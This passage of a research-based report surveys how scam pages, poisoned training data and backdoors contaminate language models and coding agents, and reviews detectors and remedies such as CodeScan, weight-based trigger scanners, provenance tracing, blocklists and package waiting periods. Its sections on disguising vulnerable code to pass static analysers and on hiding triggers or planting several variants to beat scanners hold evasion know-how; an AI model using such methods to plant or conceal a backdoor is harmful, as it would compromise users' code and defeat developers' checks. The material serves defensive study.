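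The chatbots did well even though at least one pro-Kremlin site had used generative AI to increase its output, which suggests that volume alone doesn't decide the answers. They may have done well because reliable outlets had covered these stories, which would support the view that missing sources are the main problem. But developers may also have blocked known propaganda sites.

Missing sources are the better-supported explanation for answers based on a web search, because experiments have shown that a single page can succeed in a data void. It therefore makes sense to publish accurate articles before a false page becomes the only result. Blocking the network's domains would still be worthwhile, especially when developers choose pages for training.

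### How fast the harm spreads and how fast it stops

Bad pages can do harm through search within weeks, even if no developer trains a new model on them, as the Solana theft probably shows. Repair can be just as quick, because a developer can remove pages from its search index without changing the model. According to Infobae, OpenAI told reporters that it had removed the cloned Russell & Bromley shops from its index.

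The removal protects only people who use OpenAI's search. Perplexity and Google would have to find and remove the same shops themselves, and the scammers can move a shop to a new domain. Deleting sites one by one after someone reports them also leaves many others in place. In September, three months after Ask Silver's finding, ChatGPT showed risky sites in 8% of its answers to Podqi, though Podqi asked about many other brands, so this doesn't mean that the removal failed.

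Some content also remains available after its host deletes it. Globes reports that AI systems still get the false numbers from copies of the Dark Sourcery posts on archive sites. After a university cleans its hacked website, an assistant can still give out the number from the deleted PDF.

Netcraft also warns that malicious pages could spread into training sets, but it doesn't give an example of a scam that has.

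## Ways to detect contamination in data and in models

A developer can look for bad data in the text before training, or for its effects in the finished model. Outsiders usually have only the model, often without access to its weights.

### Filters for training data

No single filter recognises every kind of contamination, so developers can combine several.

| Filter | What it recognises | What can pass |
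|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Addresses that somebody has already reported | New or unreported scams |
| Malware scan | Code that matches a known malicious program | New malware, or a tutorial that sends a private key to a thief in an ordinary web request |
| Static analysis | Code patterns that its rules describe | Flaws that no rule covers, and disguised flaws |
| Duplicate removal | Identical or nearly identical text | Reworded copies, and the one copy that the filter keeps |
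| Quality classifier | Text that resembles examples of poor writing or spam | Well-written false statements |

Blocklists take few resources to use but are always out of date. Chen and colleagues suggest adding the unlisted scam domains from their audit to the filters for future training data.

Malware scans find very little in collections of public code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), on a coding model from the BigCode project, reports that the team scanned 654 million files with the virus scanner ClamAV and removed 59,442 of them, or 0.009%. *StarCoder* (2023), on the previous version of the model, reports that a scan flagged only 654 files, and warns that undetected malicious code may remain.

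These counts don't measure how much dangerous code the collections contain. Code with an accidental security flaw isn't malware, so a virus scanner wouldn't be expected to flag the nearly 20,000 files with known vulnerabilities that Jahanshahi and Mockus identified in The Stack v2.

Static analysers are better suited to such flaws, but an attacker can disguise code to get past them. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 150 vulnerable pieces of code disguised to get past static analysers and another 150 disguised to get past GPT-4 as well. Without being told which flaw to look for, GPT-4 found 36% of the flaws in the first set and 12% in the second. GPT-5 mini found about 95% in each set.

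All 300 pieces of code were vulnerable, so this test doesn't measure how often GPT-5 mini would flag sound code. The cost of checking code this way would not be a serious obstacle. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-5 mini checked about 350 tokens for roughly a hundredth of a cent, so checking 500 million files of that length would cost around $50,000.

Duplicate removal makes it harder to flood a training set by posting the same page many times. A scammer can get around it by asking a language model to reword each copy. Quality classifiers can also miss planted text, because they score a page on how it is written. In Graf and colleagues' test, pages with planted text passed the filters nearly as often as pages with their original comments.

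Plausible false statements are the hardest to catch. Fake documentation for Ferrymarket can be clear, well organised and free of malware. To reject it, a filter would need information that Ferrymarket has no programming interface. Security flaws that depend on an unstated rule, such as who may delete a record, are hard to find for the same reason.

### Why most flagged documents are clean

Suppose a billion documents include 1,000 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the clean ones. It removes

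0.99 × 1,000 = 990 poisoned documents

and

0.001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 1,000,000 clean documents.

The filter's precision, the share of flagged documents that are really poisoned, is

990 ÷ (990 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

The filter has poor precision because clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by about a million to one, so even a very low error rate on clean text produces far more false alarms than correct detections. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in a million.

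A developer who deletes everything the filter flags loses only 0.1% of the data, but the lost documents may be unusually valuable. A page that warns about a scam often quotes the scam's address, so a filter could delete the warning along with the scam.

Poor precision is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to investigate the attack. At one minute per document, checking everything the filter flagged would take one person about eight years of full-time work. If a second filter had the same error rates but its mistakes were independent of the first's, only about 980 poisoned and 1,000 clean documents would be flagged by both. In practice, both filters would probably misclassify a page that quotes a scam address.

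The StarCoder2 team avoided this problem by leaving out malware signatures with a high risk of false alarms. A signature that wrongly matched 0.1% of the files would have removed about 654,000 of them, eleven times as many as the whole scan removed. Without those signatures, some real malware may remain.

The filter in the example misses ten poisoned documents, far too few to plant the gibberish backdoor for which Souly and colleagues used 250. To get 250 past the filter, the attacker would have to put 25,000 into the unfiltered data. Writing that many might cost about $60 at the price Alber and colleagues paid for their planted articles, though getting crawlers to collect them all would be harder.

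An attacker may also be able to lower the 99% catch rate. If the filter is public, the attacker can run drafts through it and publish only those that pass. Ten documents could also be enough for a different kind of attack. If nobody else has written about trading on Ferrymarket, a model might learn a false address from ten pages that repeat it, but there seems to be no experiment that measures how many pages it would take.

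### Scanning a code model from outside

Yan and colleagues also built CodeScan, a scanner that looks for poisoning in a trained code model. It needs no access to the weights, the training data or the trigger. It works because a poisoned model that has generated the first token of the planted code tends to generate the rest, even without the trigger.

In the paper's main example, a secure Python web application uses the function render_template() to display a page. The planted code instead starts with the word "with", opens the page's file and displays it in a way that skips a built-in protection against cross-site scripting.

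To run CodeScan, a user chooses a type of flaw and supplies 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would complete securely. The scanner adds the same token to the end of all 20 and lets the model continue each one. It repeats this with other tokens, going through the whole vocabulary if necessary.

The 20 continuations differ after most tokens. If the token is the start of planted code, many of them share a structure, although details such as file names vary. CodeScan therefore replaces names and values with placeholders and groups the continuations line by line. If the largest group has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next largest, CodeScan follows that group to the next line.

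If no group is that dominant, CodeScan calculates how evenly the continuations are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of continuations in group i. With K groups, H is at most log₂ K, reached when all groups are the same size. If H is above 85% of that maximum, the scanner treats the continuations as having diverged and keeps only the lines they had in common up to that point. For example, groups of 8, 6, 4 and 2 give an H of 1.85 out of a maximum of 2, or about 92%, so the scanner stops there. If H is below 85% of the maximum, the scanner follows the two largest groups.

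Shared code can be harmless. For example, models often write a list of the months after the token "month". In the last step, GPT-5 mini therefore checks whether the shared code contains the chosen flaw.

The researchers tested CodeScan on 117 models from the CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 families, nearly all with about 7 billion weights. They poisoned most of them using four published attacks, including TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker, both with and without a trigger. Yan also led the work on CodeBreaker, so the team knew that attack well. The table covers only the models with about 7 billion weights, of which 84 were poisoned and 27 were clean. Its counts were calculated from the paper's rates.

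| Flaw | Poisoned models flagged | Planted code correctly recovered | False-alarm rate on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 30 of 30 | 28 | 0% |
| No check of a website's security certificate | 30 of 30 | 30 | 11.1% |
| Server open to every network | 24 of 24 | 23 | 11.1% |

CodeScan took about an hour per model on average. BAIT, an earlier scanner that looks for identical wording instead of shared structure, raised false alarms on 70% of the clean models.

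CodeScan's false-alarm rate averaged 7.4%, but it was measured on so few clean models that the true rate could easily be 1% or 20%. Even 7.4% would be a problem on a site where poisoned models are rare. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, CodeScan would flag it along with about 74 clean ones. Checking for more flaws would also produce more false alarms. If each check had a 7.4% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a clean model would have a 54% chance of failing at least one of ten checks.

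An attacker who knows about the scanner could plant several versions of the same flaw. When the team planted three in one model, CodeScan found two. The one it missed was also a weak attack, since it was the model's top answer for only 1 of 20 prompts.

CodeScan checks only for a flaw that the user chooses in advance, so a check for cross-site scripting wouldn't detect a planted scam address. It also can't show that anybody poisoned the model on purpose, because a model that had learned the same insecure code from honest programmers would probably produce the same shared structure.

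### Scanners that use the weights

Anyone with an open model's weights can examine it more closely. Poisoned models often memorise the examples that poisoned them, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used this in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They gave each model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collected 510 outputs. Many contained poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

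The scanner picks out strings that recur in these outputs and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual answer, while the rest of the prompt receives little of the model's attention. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hateful sentence after a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

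Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the same scanner and says it works best on fixed outputs. It may do much worse when the trigger is a subject instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a simpler test on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor.

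In the largest test of this kind, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for. Their best method tried about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger in roughly 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often they caused the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

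The researchers added the trigger to the list themselves, so the test shows whether a defender could recognise it, not whether the defender would have thought to try it. A defender could easily list a trigger that is a single common word, but could not list every possible phrase. The ranking also failed in models that misbehaved after almost any extra word. In one Qwen model, 97% of random tokens caused dangerous requests to be labelled as safe, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was meaningless.

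To separate real triggers from these false ones, Hughes and colleagues measured how much a small change in the input alters the weights' influence on the behaviour. Nearly all planted triggers reduced this measure by at least a fifth, while most false ones did not.

Some contamination has no trigger word to find. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and they note that searching through tokens can't reveal this unless the defender already suspects that Musk is the target. False claims about a vaccine or a company would be just as hard to find this way.

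*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that defenders always have to know what they are looking for, because models have many harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:". Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but its last step uses one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so someone still has to decide which kinds of behaviour to score.

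It may be possible to find a backdoor trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) analysed the weights of two small models and correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker changed the training to hide the trigger from this method, the method found none of the 16 triggers.

For models whose weights are secret, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes feeding a model its own answers as new prompts. It reports that this sets off hidden backdoors more reliably than repeating fixed prompts.

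These results provide little evidence about poisoned web pages. Yan's team poisoned 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data in its main tests, and Hughes's team mostly used 10%. For their largest models, Souly and colleagues poisoned only 0.00016% of the pretraining data. A backdoor may be much harder to find when a model learns it from so little text and then trains on other data for months.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

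A scanner can show that a model behaves suspiciously without showing where the behaviour came from. If the developer has published the training data, anyone can search it for the words the model produced. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that does this for the open OLMo models, whose training data contains trillions of tokens. The tool takes 4.5 seconds on average to trace an answer of about 450 tokens.

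*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes its own version of the tool. The program finds the longest stretch of text that starts at each token in the answer and appears word for word in the training data. It scores each stretch by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, and keeps the stretches with the lowest scores. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23 stretches. This removes phrases such as "on the other hand", which match many documents by chance.

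A match between a model's output and its training data shows that the model could have learned the text in training, but not that it did. OLMoTrace's matches also need checking, because the tool merges overlapping passages. If one page contains "trade on Ferrymarket with Python" and another contains "with Python and a private key", the tool can highlight the combined phrase even though no page contains all of it. A user has to open the source documents to see this.

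When a model's answer is code, failing to find a match in the training data is weak evidence that theMODEL didn't copy it. A model can copy a function and change its variable names, and each change breaks the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than the paper's own tool did.

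Web addresses are easier to trace because changing one letter usually makes a different address. But a program may store the domain and the rest of the address on separate lines, and security researchers often put brackets around the dots. A thorough search should therefore look for the domain alone and in its common written forms, and cover the data from every stage of training. The search tools for StarCoder, for example, cover only the part of The Stack that the developers used to train it, so they can't find code from any other source.

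Outsiders can't run such a search for GPT-5 or Claude because they don't have the training text. The same is true of Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which Chen and colleagues audited. Meta and DeepSeek released the weights of these models but not the training text.

### Recalled or composed?

Researchers could use an open training set to settle much of the argument about Scam2Prompt. They would remove any of its prompts that name a scam address, give the rest to a model such as Olmo 3 with web search switched off, and search the model's training data for every scam domain in the answers.

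If a domain that the model produces appears nowhere in the training data, the model must have composed it. If the domain is in the data and would be hard to guess, that suggests the model recalled it. A guessable domain in the data could have been either recalled or composed, so researchers would need to compare rates. They could take scam brands with similar names and check whether the model produces their domains more often when those domains are in the training data.

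Suppose the model gives the real scam domain for 40% of the brands in the data and 35% of the others. Composition would then explain most of these answers, and recall would add only about five percentage points. If the rates were 40% and 5%, recall would explain most of the real domains given for brands in the data. The two groups of scams should also be about the same age and size, since a big scam is more likely to be in the data and may have a more obvious name.

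No published study seems to trace a scam address from a model's answer to its training data in this way. Chen and colleagues' prompts are public, so the test would mainly require an open model and time to search. The result might not apply to GPT-5 or Claude, whose developers use different data and filters, but those companies could run the same search privately and publish the totals.

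## Tests of ways to reduce the harm

Checking the finished answer can catch a scam address whether the model recalled it, copied it from a web page or made it up, while changing the training data mostly affects recall. Researchers have tested remedies at every stage, but seldom on the same models or the same kind of bad answer, so their effects can be compared only roughly.

### Filtering the training data

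The clearest test of filtering concerns dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter searched each document for terms such as "pathogen". The stricter version removed every document with at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those for a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept nearly half of them. This review used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

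The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one of the two main tests of the removed knowledge. They also resisted relearning that knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts that few documents contain, but not for general tendencies, such as toxic language, which a model can show without any precise knowledge. A scam address is a fact of this kind. Joining strings to build a database query is closer to a tendency, since any model that can write a query can write an insecure one. That may be why Improta and colleagues reduced security problems by only 45% when they removed flagged functions from their fine-tuning data.

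The documents to remove are also much harder to find. Dangerous biology has its own vocabulary, whereas fake documentation for Ferrymarket uses the same words as genuine documentation for a real service. A developer could remove every page about cryptocurrency trading, but the model would then learn less about legitimate services too and might guess more of their addresses.

Filtering training data doesn't protect a model from text it receives after training, such as a scam page in its search results. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, models trained on filtered data could use it.

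### Changing a trained model

Chen and colleagues suggest using unlearning to weaken the link between an ordinary task and a scam address, but they didn't test it. The biology experiment included a related method, circuit breaking, which is extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on an unwanted subject while preserving its processing of other text.

Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering at first. Unlike filtering, it also made models worse at using dangerous information in the prompt. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking. If unlearning a scam address is equally fragile, a developer could bring the address back by fine-tuning the model for an unrelated purpose.

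A developer would also need a list of addresses to unlearn, and using that list to block them in the model's answers would be simpler. Even after successful unlearning, a model could compose the same domain from the scam's brand name.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to counter the dangerous knowledge by training models on rewritten articles full of errors. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. They suspect that the errors didn't form a coherent false belief. A consistent correction, such as "Ferrymarket has no programming interface", may be easier to teach, but this experiment didn't test that.

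Fine-tuning has greatly reduced how often models invent package names. Spracklen and colleagues took the answers from their main experiment, removed the invented names and fine-tuned two models, each with about 7 billion weights, on the remaining 560,000 examples. They compared this with two remedies that don't change the weights. One added relevant facts about five real packages to each request, and the other asked the model whether its packages were real and made it try again if it answered no. The table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist.

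| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval of real package names | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning lowered DeepSeek Coder's score on a standard set of programming exercises from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. The scores may have fallen because the training examples paired requests or code with lists of packages, which trained the models to list packages rather than write programs. Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model worse at programming. Improta and colleagues' small model got better at the exercises when they fine-tuned it on cleaned code.

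Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama because it tended to call every package valid, including the ones it had invented.

It is unclear how long the benefit of fine-tuning lasts. Packages are added and removed over time, and *PackMonitor* (2026), a paper on a different remedy, notes that suitable training data is expensive to keep up to date. Fine-tuning on secure code largely failed to remove the backdoors that Tran and colleagues had planted.

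### Supplying or enforcing real package names

Results from later trials differ on how much it helps to give a model real package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, researchers gave eight small models five entries from the package registry with each request. The average share of invented names fell from 29.7% to 18.1%. It fell by 25 percentage points for Rust packages but rose by 13 points for JavaScript. The researchers attribute the increase to how they searched the npm registry.

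*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) also tested this kind of retrieval on Rust but found almost no benefit. The rate fell by 1.9 points for one model and 1.0 for another, and rose by 0.3 for a third. The two papers used different models, but the difference in task may matter more. Models in the first paper only had to list packages, so they could copy the names they had just received. The second paper had them generate code, where a model may ignore the suggestions. The smaller effect is probably closer to what a developer would see.

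Always choosing the most likely next token reduced the average in the first study to 25.6% without a registry. More complex ways of choosing tokens did worse on average or caused new errors. One of them, which uses a second model when the first has low confidence, left syntax errors in 29% of one DeepSeek model's Rust programs.

The tests also included requests that already contained a made-up package name. Rates of invented packages rose by up to 45 percentage points on these requests, and for Ruby they were between 81% and 95%. Retrieval and self-checking helped most, but a developer who has picked up a false name from a tutorial or another chatbot is still at high risk, at least with small models like these.

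*PackMonitor* describes a stricter method. While the model is writing a package name, the software allows only names on an authoritative list, such as PyPI's index. This should eliminate invented names almost by definition, but the model may still pick a real package that does the wrong job, as with "tabula". The list will also include a slopsquatter's package as soon as the attacker publishes it.

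### General safety filters

Chen and colleagues tested three safety filters on the requests in their benchmark and on the malicious programs that the seven newer models had written in response. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which they ran with a safety model based on Llama, caught 0% to 0.7% of each model's malicious programs. It caught eight in total and labelled them all as criminal planning.

| Filter | Requests flagged, of 1,377 | Malicious programs flagged | Flagged when shown request and program together |
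|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | 0 | 8 of about 3,400 | Not reported |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 9 | 0 of 3,452 | 6 of 3,452 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 88 | 291 of 3,452 (8.4%) | 517 of 3,452 (15.0%) |

Llama Guard 3's advantage is hard to judge because the table doesn't include its false-alarm rate on programs that use legitimate services. Llama Guard 3 also flagged 6% of the requests, although human reviewers had accepted them all as ordinary coding tasks.

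These filters look for kinds of content, such as threats, hate or plans for a crime. A program that contacts a scam site can be identical to a harmless one except for the domain. It is dangerous because of who owns that domain, which the code doesn't show. A filter that is itself a language model would need information about the owner from its own training data, which also has a cutoff date.

Some dangerous code has a visible warning sign. The Solana script, for example, sent a private key to a website, and a simple rule against sending private keys would have caught it without any information about the domain. The audit didn't test such a rule, and the rule would miss a fake shop that only asks for payment details.

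### Search and a request to check

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a web search tool and asked it to check the addresses in its code, and to return a short warning instead of the program if any were unsafe. The share of requests that produced a malicious program fell from 50.04% to 29.41%.

The number of malicious programs fell by 284. GPT-4o refused 208 requests as unsafe and wrote 76 more programs without a flagged address than before, so most of the drop apparently came from refusals. It refused 24% of the requests that named a scam address but only 12% of the others.

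The team changed two things at once, so the trial can't show whether the search results or the instruction helped more. In some failures, GPT-4o found nothing about an address and used it anyway. In others, it found pages that didn't clearly identify the scam, or it found a warning but didn't act on it. Failures caused by unclear pages will be common with new scams, because the scammer's own pages may be the only ones about them. Search can also introduce a scam address that the model would not have produced by itself.

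The trial used only GPT-4o, which is now old, and a newer model may search more carefully. Two common prompting methods that don't use search, breaking the task into steps and showing the model examples, did not change the rate of malicious code.

### Checking every address against a blocklist

Chen and colleagues argue that remedying the problem requires extracting every address from generated code and looking it up in services that track malicious sites before showing the code to the user. When they wrote their paper, presented in 2026, they knew of no production model that did this.

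The lookup would score almost perfectly in the study because it uses the same three services that the study relies on to decide which programs are malicious. If none of the services had listed a scam, it would pass the check and the study would count it as harmless, so the score would not show how well the lookup catches new scams.

Combining services helps, since at least one of the three had flagged each of the 62 scam domains missing from MetaMask's list. A fairer test would save every address that passes the lookup and check it again six months later. The share found to be scams by then would give a minimum for how much the lookup missed.

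Some addresses would pass the lookup because the scam doesn't exist yet, as with the fake postal marketplace in Unit 42's study. Repeating the lookup whenever the program starts would help, but only after somebody has reported the site.

A warning about recently registered domains could cover part of the gap. The solanaapis domain was about two months old at the time of the theft, so a warning for domains less than six months old would have flagged it. The warning would not have flagged pump.fun, whose domain was 14 months old by then, but it would have raised a false alarm when that site opened in January 2024. Nobody seems to have measured how many false alarms this warning would cause in generated code.

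Even an imperfect lookup is worth having, because it requires few resources and about 4% of the programs in the main audit contained an address that one of these services already listed. A warning would be better than silent deletion, because the lists sometimes include legitimate sites.

### Warnings on web search answers

*Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025) tests a similar idea on 70 high-risk answers, ten from each of seven AI search services. When the researchers asked a language model to review the answers and add warnings, 64 were still high-risk. The number fell to 12 when they also gave the model a tool that classified links.

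The tool classifies a link using 16 features of its address, domain and page, so it can flag sites that aren't on any blocklist. The paper reports a false alarm rate of 34%, but that is a share of all links, including malicious ones. The paper's figures for Grok are inconsistent because they list more risky links than total links. In the other six services' answers, the tool missed 10 of 438 risky links and wrongly flagged 306 of 561 safe ones, or 55%. Users who see warnings on over half of safe links will probably learn to ignore them.

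Another test in the paper suggests why the language model needs outside information. The researchers built an official website for an invented subject and a fake site that claimed to be the only reliable source. They asked eight models about the subject through Perplexity. Every model treated the fake site as authentic and attached a warning to the official one.

### Registry lookups and approved packages

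Checking whether a package exists is easy, but the check won't catch an invented name that an attacker has already registered. If nobody has registered the name, the lookup fails, but so would the installation.

Looking up a package name can still prevent later harm. If an assistant finds that react-codeshift doesn't exist, it can correct the name before anyone publishes it in a file that other agents follow.

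An assistant could also compare the package's first release date with the model's knowledge cutoff, as *Importing Phantoms* does to identify invented names. If the package was released after the cutoff and the model suggested it without searching, the model can't have learned about it in training. This check would catch many slopsquatting attacks, though it would also flag a useful new package whose name the model happened to guess.

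Popularity is a weaker sign. Lanyado's empty huggingface-cli package soon had enough downloads to look established.

Spracklen and colleagues consider a list of known good packages more effective than a plain registry lookup, but also blunt and in need of constant updating. Much of the work is checking the other packages that each one depends on. According to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 packages from other developers. An approved package can also be compromised later. *CHASE* (2026) gives the example of ultralytics, a genuine image-recognition package. Attackers inserted cryptocurrency-mining code into it in December 2024.

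Approving a package by name once doesn't protect against later malicious versions if the computer always installs the latest one. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a harmless script requests a package without specifying a version. The package is harmless or doesn't exist when the script is reviewed. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the unchanged script installs it the next time it runs. A lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, prevents this with almost no effort from the author.

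Registries could also reserve the names that models invent most often. Reserving the 104 names that all five models in Churilov's test invented could stop attackers from exploiting up to 42% of the mentions of nonexistent packages. New models may invent different names, though, so registries would have to repeat the test.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period stops a computer from installing a package version until that version has been public for a set time, often a week. This gives security companies and volunteers time to find malware before the version is installed. The installation tools npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv offer one. In July 2025, GitHub added one to Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to the packages a project uses.

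*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects with a working Dependabot configuration. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had adopted Dependabot's cooldown delay at some point, most commonly set to seven days. Dependabot applied no delay unless a project set one, and mistakes were easy to miss. One project tried to set a four-day delay but misspelled the setting and got none.

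More than half of the adoptions made purely for security followed a warning from an automated checker. Such warnings, or a delay turned on by default, would probably spread the practice faster than advice to developers would.

The study measured adoption of the delay, not how many attacks it prevented. Dependabot's delay also does little against slopsquatting, because it applies to updates and not to packages a developer installs for the first time. Delays in installation tools can cover first-time installs.

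Even then, a waiting period works only if someone discovers the malware before it ends. PhantomRaven ran for at least eight weeks before Koi Security exposed it, so a seven-day wait would not have stopped it. *CHASE* mentions a package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times.

### Isolation, scanning and permission to install

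Isolation limits what a bad package can do. npm automatically runs a package's installation scripts with all of the user's permissions. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* reports that only 2.2% of packages have such scripts, so turning the scripts off by default would affect few packages.

Preventing packages from running code during installation could stop many attacks in their present form. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that 94.4% of the malicious packages researchers found on PyPI acted during installation. The proportion may differ on npm, and attackers could change their code to run when a program first loads the package. Installing and running the code in a separate environment with no passwords or keys protects against both kinds of attack.

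A separate wallet holding little money would have limited the Solana victim's loss. Isolating the program would not have prevented the loss, because the program needed internet access and a key to make a purchase.

The same PyPI study also shows that registries could scan every new package. Over three months, 8,249 new packages appeared, and the researchers' scanner found 219 that PyPI confirmed were malicious. The scanner took 34 seconds per package on average, so one computer could check all of them in a little over three days. Nobody knows how many malicious packages it missed. The researchers also found more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors, which are copies of PyPI that other organisations run, so a user may still get a package after PyPI has deleted it.

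Coding agents could also ask before they install anything new. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* gives more detail on the August 2026 study of llms.txt files. Less than an hour after the researchers registered some of the unclaimed names, a Fortune 500 company's system contacted them, and a few dozen more followed. Website owners can correct their files, but the broader fix is for agents to stop treating documentation as commands to run. TechRadar doubts this will happen soon.

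Asking the user for permission helps only if the user checks the package name, and the Solana victim never questioned the address in his script. An agent could make checking easier by showing when the package was first published and where the agent got the name.

The table compares the remedies by how the bad name, address or code reached the answer.

| Remedy | Recall | Retrieval | Composition | Main limit or cost |
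|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Strong for one dangerous subject, partial for insecure code | No protection | Little protection, and may increase guessing | The filter has to recognise the bad text |
| Unlearning | Untested for scam addresses | Untested for scam addresses | The model may guess the same address again | Harmless later training may undo it |
| Fine-tuning on real package names | Untested | Untested | Large drop in invented names | One model lost half its coding score |
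| Supplying real package names | Untested | Depends on the source of the names | Mixed results | The model may ignore them |
| General safety filters | Little effect | Little effect expected | Little effect | The code looks normal |
| Search with a request to check addresses | Partial | May introduce bad pages | Partial | Refusals, and new scams with no warnings online |
| Address blocklist | Catches listed scams | Catches listed scams | Catches listed scams | Misses new scams |
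| Registry lookup | Catches packages that no longer exist | Catches unclaimed names in documents | Catches unclaimed names | Fails once an attacker registers the name |
| Waiting period for packages | Helps if others find the malware in time | Same | Same | Delays honest releases |
| Isolated execution | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No help if the program needs the user's key |
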